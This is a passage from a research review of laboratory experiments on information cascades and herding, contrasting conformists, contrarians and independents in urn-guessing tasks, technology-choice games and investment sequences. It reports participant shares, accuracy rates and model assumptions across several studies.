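The third person gains nothing from seeing two guesses instead of drawing a ball, because the guesses contradict each other 44 per cent of the time. Most people in that position looked at the guesses anyway, which made the record less useful to the fourth person. The majority of three independent guesses would have been right 74 per cent of the time, but many third guessers had copied and others had made mistakes. The fourth person could expect to be right 66.2 per cent of the time by following the majority and 66.7 per cent by drawing a ball.

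A ball was therefore at least slightly better in every position, yet most people in the last two positions chose to look at others, which shows a bias towards the crowd. A general tendency to overrate private evidence cannot explain both this result and Weizsäcker's, so the size and direction of the bias seem to depend on the task.

The same participants chose a ball 83 per cent of the time when they were second of four, but 72 per cent of the time when they were second of two. The second of two has nobody after her to learn from her guess. Some participants may have wanted to give others useful information, as in Hung and Plott's groups, though Duffy and colleagues point out that people may think differently in a larger group.

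### Lone wolves and herd animals

Cascades could break at the usual rate either because everyone dissents occasionally or because a few people dissent regularly. March and Ziegelmeyer illustrate the second possibility with a population in which half the people are Bayesians, a sixth ignore their own signals, a sixth count them twice and a sixth count them three times. They call the people who ignore their own signals conformists, and this report calls them habitual copiers. After two matching choices, the third of the population who overrate their own signals would dissent when their signals contradict those choices. That rate of dissent is close to the usual one, and to what random mistakes produce.

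An experimenter needs many decisions from each person, in situations that call for different behaviour, to tell the two explanations apart. *Lone wolf or herd animal?* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), the published version of their working paper, reports on 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh, in groups of nine. Each person first guessed which urn was in use after seeing a ball that indicated the correct urn seven times in ten. The urn then either stayed the same or changed. Before guessing again, each person chose between seeing a new ball and seeing the other eight people's first guesses.

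The researchers varied the chance that the urn would stay the same. If it was 90 per cent, following the earlier majority was right 82 per cent of the time, which was better than relying on a new ball. If it was 60 per cent, following the majority was right only 58 per cent of the time, so relying on a new ball was better. If it was 10 per cent, the best strategy was to look at the majority and do the opposite, which was also right 82 per cent of the time. Each participant made 48 decisions in the 60 per cent condition and 48 in one of the other two.

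| Type | Share of participants | Expected accuracy of second guess | Loss from imperfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong bias | 63.2% | 73.1% | 5.7% |
| Lone wolves (chose a ball more than three quarters of the time) | 19.4% | 65.5% | 20.3% |
| Herd animals (chose others' guesses more than three quarters of the time) | 17.4% | 68.7% | 14.1% |

The best possible strategy was 76 per cent accurate. The last column shows each group's shortfall as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst possible results. Lone wolves had the largest shortfall, partly because they were more likely to guess against the information they had chosen.

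Seventeen people chose the same source all 96 times, although they learned after every round what the other source would have told them. A model in which everyone has the same tendency to make mistakes fits the group averages well, but it cannot account for this behavior. A substantial minority apparently has a fixed habit, while most people look at others when it is useful. Duffy and colleagues leave open whether this habit is a preference or a rule of thumb.

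Lone wolves resemble independents, although some sometimes looked at others' guesses. Herd animals are not necessarily conformists, because people can choose to see what others did without wanting to do the same.

### Following a majority that has learned something

Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, studied how people choose when their only information is what the majority chose. In their experiment, 70 students in Zurich chose repeatedly between a red and a blue "technology", one of which paid 38 points on average and the other 30. Thirty of them, in groups of five, saw their own payoffs and could learn from experience. The other 40 saw only how many people in one of these groups had just chosen each colour.

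Efferson and colleagues use "conformist" for someone who exaggerates the majority, so that when 60 per cent of people choose an option, she is more than 60 per cent likely to choose it too. This differs from the definition used here, since a person may exaggerate a majority only because she thinks it is probably right.

After the experiment, 28 of the 40 participants said they had tended to follow the majority, 11 said they had followed neither side, and one said they had followed the minority. Their choices broadly matched their answers. The model that the researchers fitted to the 28 followers put the chance of choosing red at 75 per cent when the majority for red was three to two, and at 88 per cent when it was four to one. The other 12, whom Efferson and colleagues call mavericks, on average hardly responded to the numbers on each side. They had no private signal to use instead, so in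 effect they were guessing.

People who followed the majority more strongly earned more. By the end of each 25-round block, about 80 per cent of the people who could see their payoffs were choosing the better colour. If five people are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently, their majority is right 94 per cent of the time. Copying that majority would earn an average of 37.5 points a round, compared with 34 for guessing.

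Following the majority never lost money on average in this experiment, so the results cannot show whether people followed it because they like to conform or because it was sensible. The quiz that Mori and colleagues ran has the same problem.

### Whether true contrarians appear

Independents, careless people and contrarians can all dissent from the same crowd. Their behaviour differs once an experimenter changes the evidence.

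| Person | When her signal agrees with the crowd | When she knows the crowd chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Chooses what the crowd chose | Follows her signal |
| Makes random mistakes | Dissents occasionally | Usually follows her signal, with mistakes in both directions |
| Contrarian | Still dissents, if her taste is strong enough | Leans away from the crowd |

An experiment therefore has to vary a person's private signal and the record of others' choices one at a time. It should also include crowds whose choices carry no information, since people would respond to them only out of a taste for following or opposing others, or because they apply a fixed rule. Having each person decide repeatedly would show whether the same people keep dissenting.

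Goeree and Yariv (2015) tested for conformity by letting participants choose between receiving a private signal and seeing the choices of earlier people who had not received one. According to Duffy and colleagues (2019), those earlier choices should have been worthless as evidence, but about a third of participants still asked to see them. Goeree and Yariv concluded that many people may herd as a rule of thumb. Confusion or a wish to avoid being the only one to lose could also explain the result.

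There is no comparable result here for contrarians. The closest evidence comes from the 2021 experiment by Duffy and colleagues, because opposing the majority was a mistake in one condition and the best choice in another. The table shows each type of decision as a share of all decisions in that condition.

| Best strategy | Looked at others and followed | Looked at others and opposed | Drew a ball |
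|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 76.1% | 2.8% | 21.1% |
| Oppose the majority | 3.0% | 75.5% | 21.4% |
| Draw a ball | 19.9% | 1.5% | 78.6% |

People readily opposed the majority when opposing paid. When following paid, they opposed it only 2.8 per cent of the time, about as often as they followed it when opposing paid, which suggests that both were mistakes. Figures in the 2015 working paper also rule out that any participant was a committed opponent. When following paid, participants looked at the majority and opposed it in an average of 1.3 of the 48 rounds, and the variation between people is too small for even one of the 72 participants to have done so in half of the rounds.

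Contrarian tastes may still matter in other settings. People in this experiment made private choices about the colour of an urn, and a person who likes to stand out may do so only when others are watching or when the choice reflects something about her. Mercier and Morin report that telling people opinion poll results sometimes moves them towards the majority and sometimes towards the minority, without a consistent pattern. A taste for differing could contribute to the shifts towards the minority, but so could sympathy for the weaker side.

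People also do the opposite of others when they have evidence that others chose badly. *Models and Anti-Models* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2006) used the same kind of technology choice, but each round the 42 participants could learn which colour had produced either the highest or the lowest payoff in a group of five. They asked about the lowest payoff roughly a quarter of the time. When they did, they usually chose the other colour in early rounds, but by the final round they chose the lowest-paying colour about half the time.

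It was reasonable for people to switch from avoiding the worst-paid colour to copying it. At first, the five people were about equally likely to choose either colour, so a very low payoff was evidence against the colour that had produced it. Later, most of the five had found the better colour, and when nearly everyone chooses the same colour, the lowest payoff usually comes from that colour too, through bad luck. People who switched were responding to the information in the lowest payoff, whereas a person with a fixed rule of opposition would have kept avoiding the worst-paid colour. They would have done even better by asking about the highest payoff every time.

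Experimenters can also create contrarians by changing the payoffs. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2007) did this in an internet experiment where a person's payoff could depend on how many others made the same choice, as it does with congestion. Such experiments can test how people behave when they have a known reason to differ, but not how many would want to differ without the payment.

### When inaction is invisible

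The studies described so far let people see a full record or an exact count of earlier choices, but observers often see only those who acted. An entrepreneur, for example, can see which firms have bought a new machine but not which firms considered it and declined. Cavatorta and colleagues tested this situation with 195 participants, mainly students at University College London, in groups of 3, 10 or 19. Each person had a signal that was right 70 per cent of the time and saw how many earlier people had invested. Nobody knew how many had declined, or their own place in the sequence.

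In theory, cascades can form on investing but not on refusing to invest. If people with good signals always declined after seeing no investments, nobody would ever invest. Seeing no investments would then carry no information, so a person with a good signal should invest.

The researchers asked everyone in advance what they would do for every possible number of earlier investments and for both signals. A person who gives the same answer for both signals is ignoring her signal.

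| Group size | Investments needed to start a cascade, in theory | Would invest with a good signal after seeing no investments | Would invest with either signal once a cascade should have started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71% | 82% |
| 10 | 4 | 46% | 64% |
| 19 | 7 | 41% | 51% |

Everyone in the third column should have invested. In the larger groups, mistakes there cost little because a person with a good signal who sees no investments faces nearly even odds, only 1.03 to 1 in favour of investing in a group of ten. But random mistakes would leave the investment rate just above one half, and in both larger groups it was below that. Participants also had more reason to follow a good signal than these odds suggest, because others were reluctant to invest, which made seeing no investments weaker evidence against investing than in theory.

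The same groups therefore followed others too much when they saw no investments and too little when they saw many. Neither a fixed tendency to overrate one's own signal nor a uniform taste for conformity explains both errors. People who see no investments may imagine that many others before them declined, although they may just be early in the sequence.

### Whether people notice that others are copying

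In the urn task, people are poor at judging how much others are copying. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which participants trusted a unanimous group just as much when its members had heard one another's guesses as when they had guessed in private. When researchers asked participants to compare the two groups directly, about 35 to 40 per cent considered the first more informative, about 35 to 40 per cent considered the second more informative, and the rest had no preference.

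Richardson and colleagues suspected that people would be more alert if there was an obvious social reason to copy. In their first experiment, 238 online participants read about a team of five choosing between a blue and a yellow model plane. Four members privately preferred blue, but the fifth, who preferred yellow, spoke first. In one version of the story, the first speaker was very popular. Participants predicted what each later speaker would say and privately believe.

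| First speaker | Expected at least one blue supporter to vote yellow | Expected all four to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Described as very popular | 88 of 118 | 52 of 118 |
| Status not mentioned | 46 of 120 | 19 of 120 |

In both versions, about three quarters of participants expected all four to keep believing that blue was better. Participants also favoured blue themselves, equally strongly in both versions, even though many expected the team to settle on yellow when the first person to support it was popular. They understood that social pressure can sway votes and create a false consensus.

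The researchers told participants what everyone privately believed at the start, which real onlookers don't know. The experiment shows that people can work out how copying spreads when they know the original opinions, but not that they can infer those opinions from the votes alone.

Rank can affect people's own decisions as well as their predictions about others. In a second study, Schöbel and colleagues turned the urn task into a medical diagnosis and varied the seniority of an earlier decision maker. People gave more weight to the decision of someone with greater authority, especially when it contradicted their own evidence. They may have been deferring to rank or assuming that senior doctors know more.

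### Which assumptions the evidence supports

Models that include some independents have better support than the standard model, in which everyone weighs the evidence correctly. Duffy and colleagues also found both lone wolves and herd animals among the participants in the older cascade experiments. Laboratory cascades become more stable as they grow, as they do in models with independents. There is much less support for models in which everyone has the same taste for differing, or for models of choices about facts in which a tenth or more of the population always opposes the majority.

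The assumption that everyone knows how common each type is looks doubtful, because many people in the third and fourth positions of Duffy and colleagues' sequences overlooked ties, mistakes and copying. Bohren's model, in which people misjudge how many others act independently, fits this behaviour better, although the experiments do not show that everyone makes the same misjudgement.

Random mistakes make the record of choices less informative to an onlooker, just as automatic opponents do. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 19 per cent of people are independents whose signals are right two times in three, and the rest follow an established crowd. About 9 choices then provide as much evidence as one private signal made public. If 3 per cent of people choose against the crowd by mistake, whatever their signals, it takes about 12.
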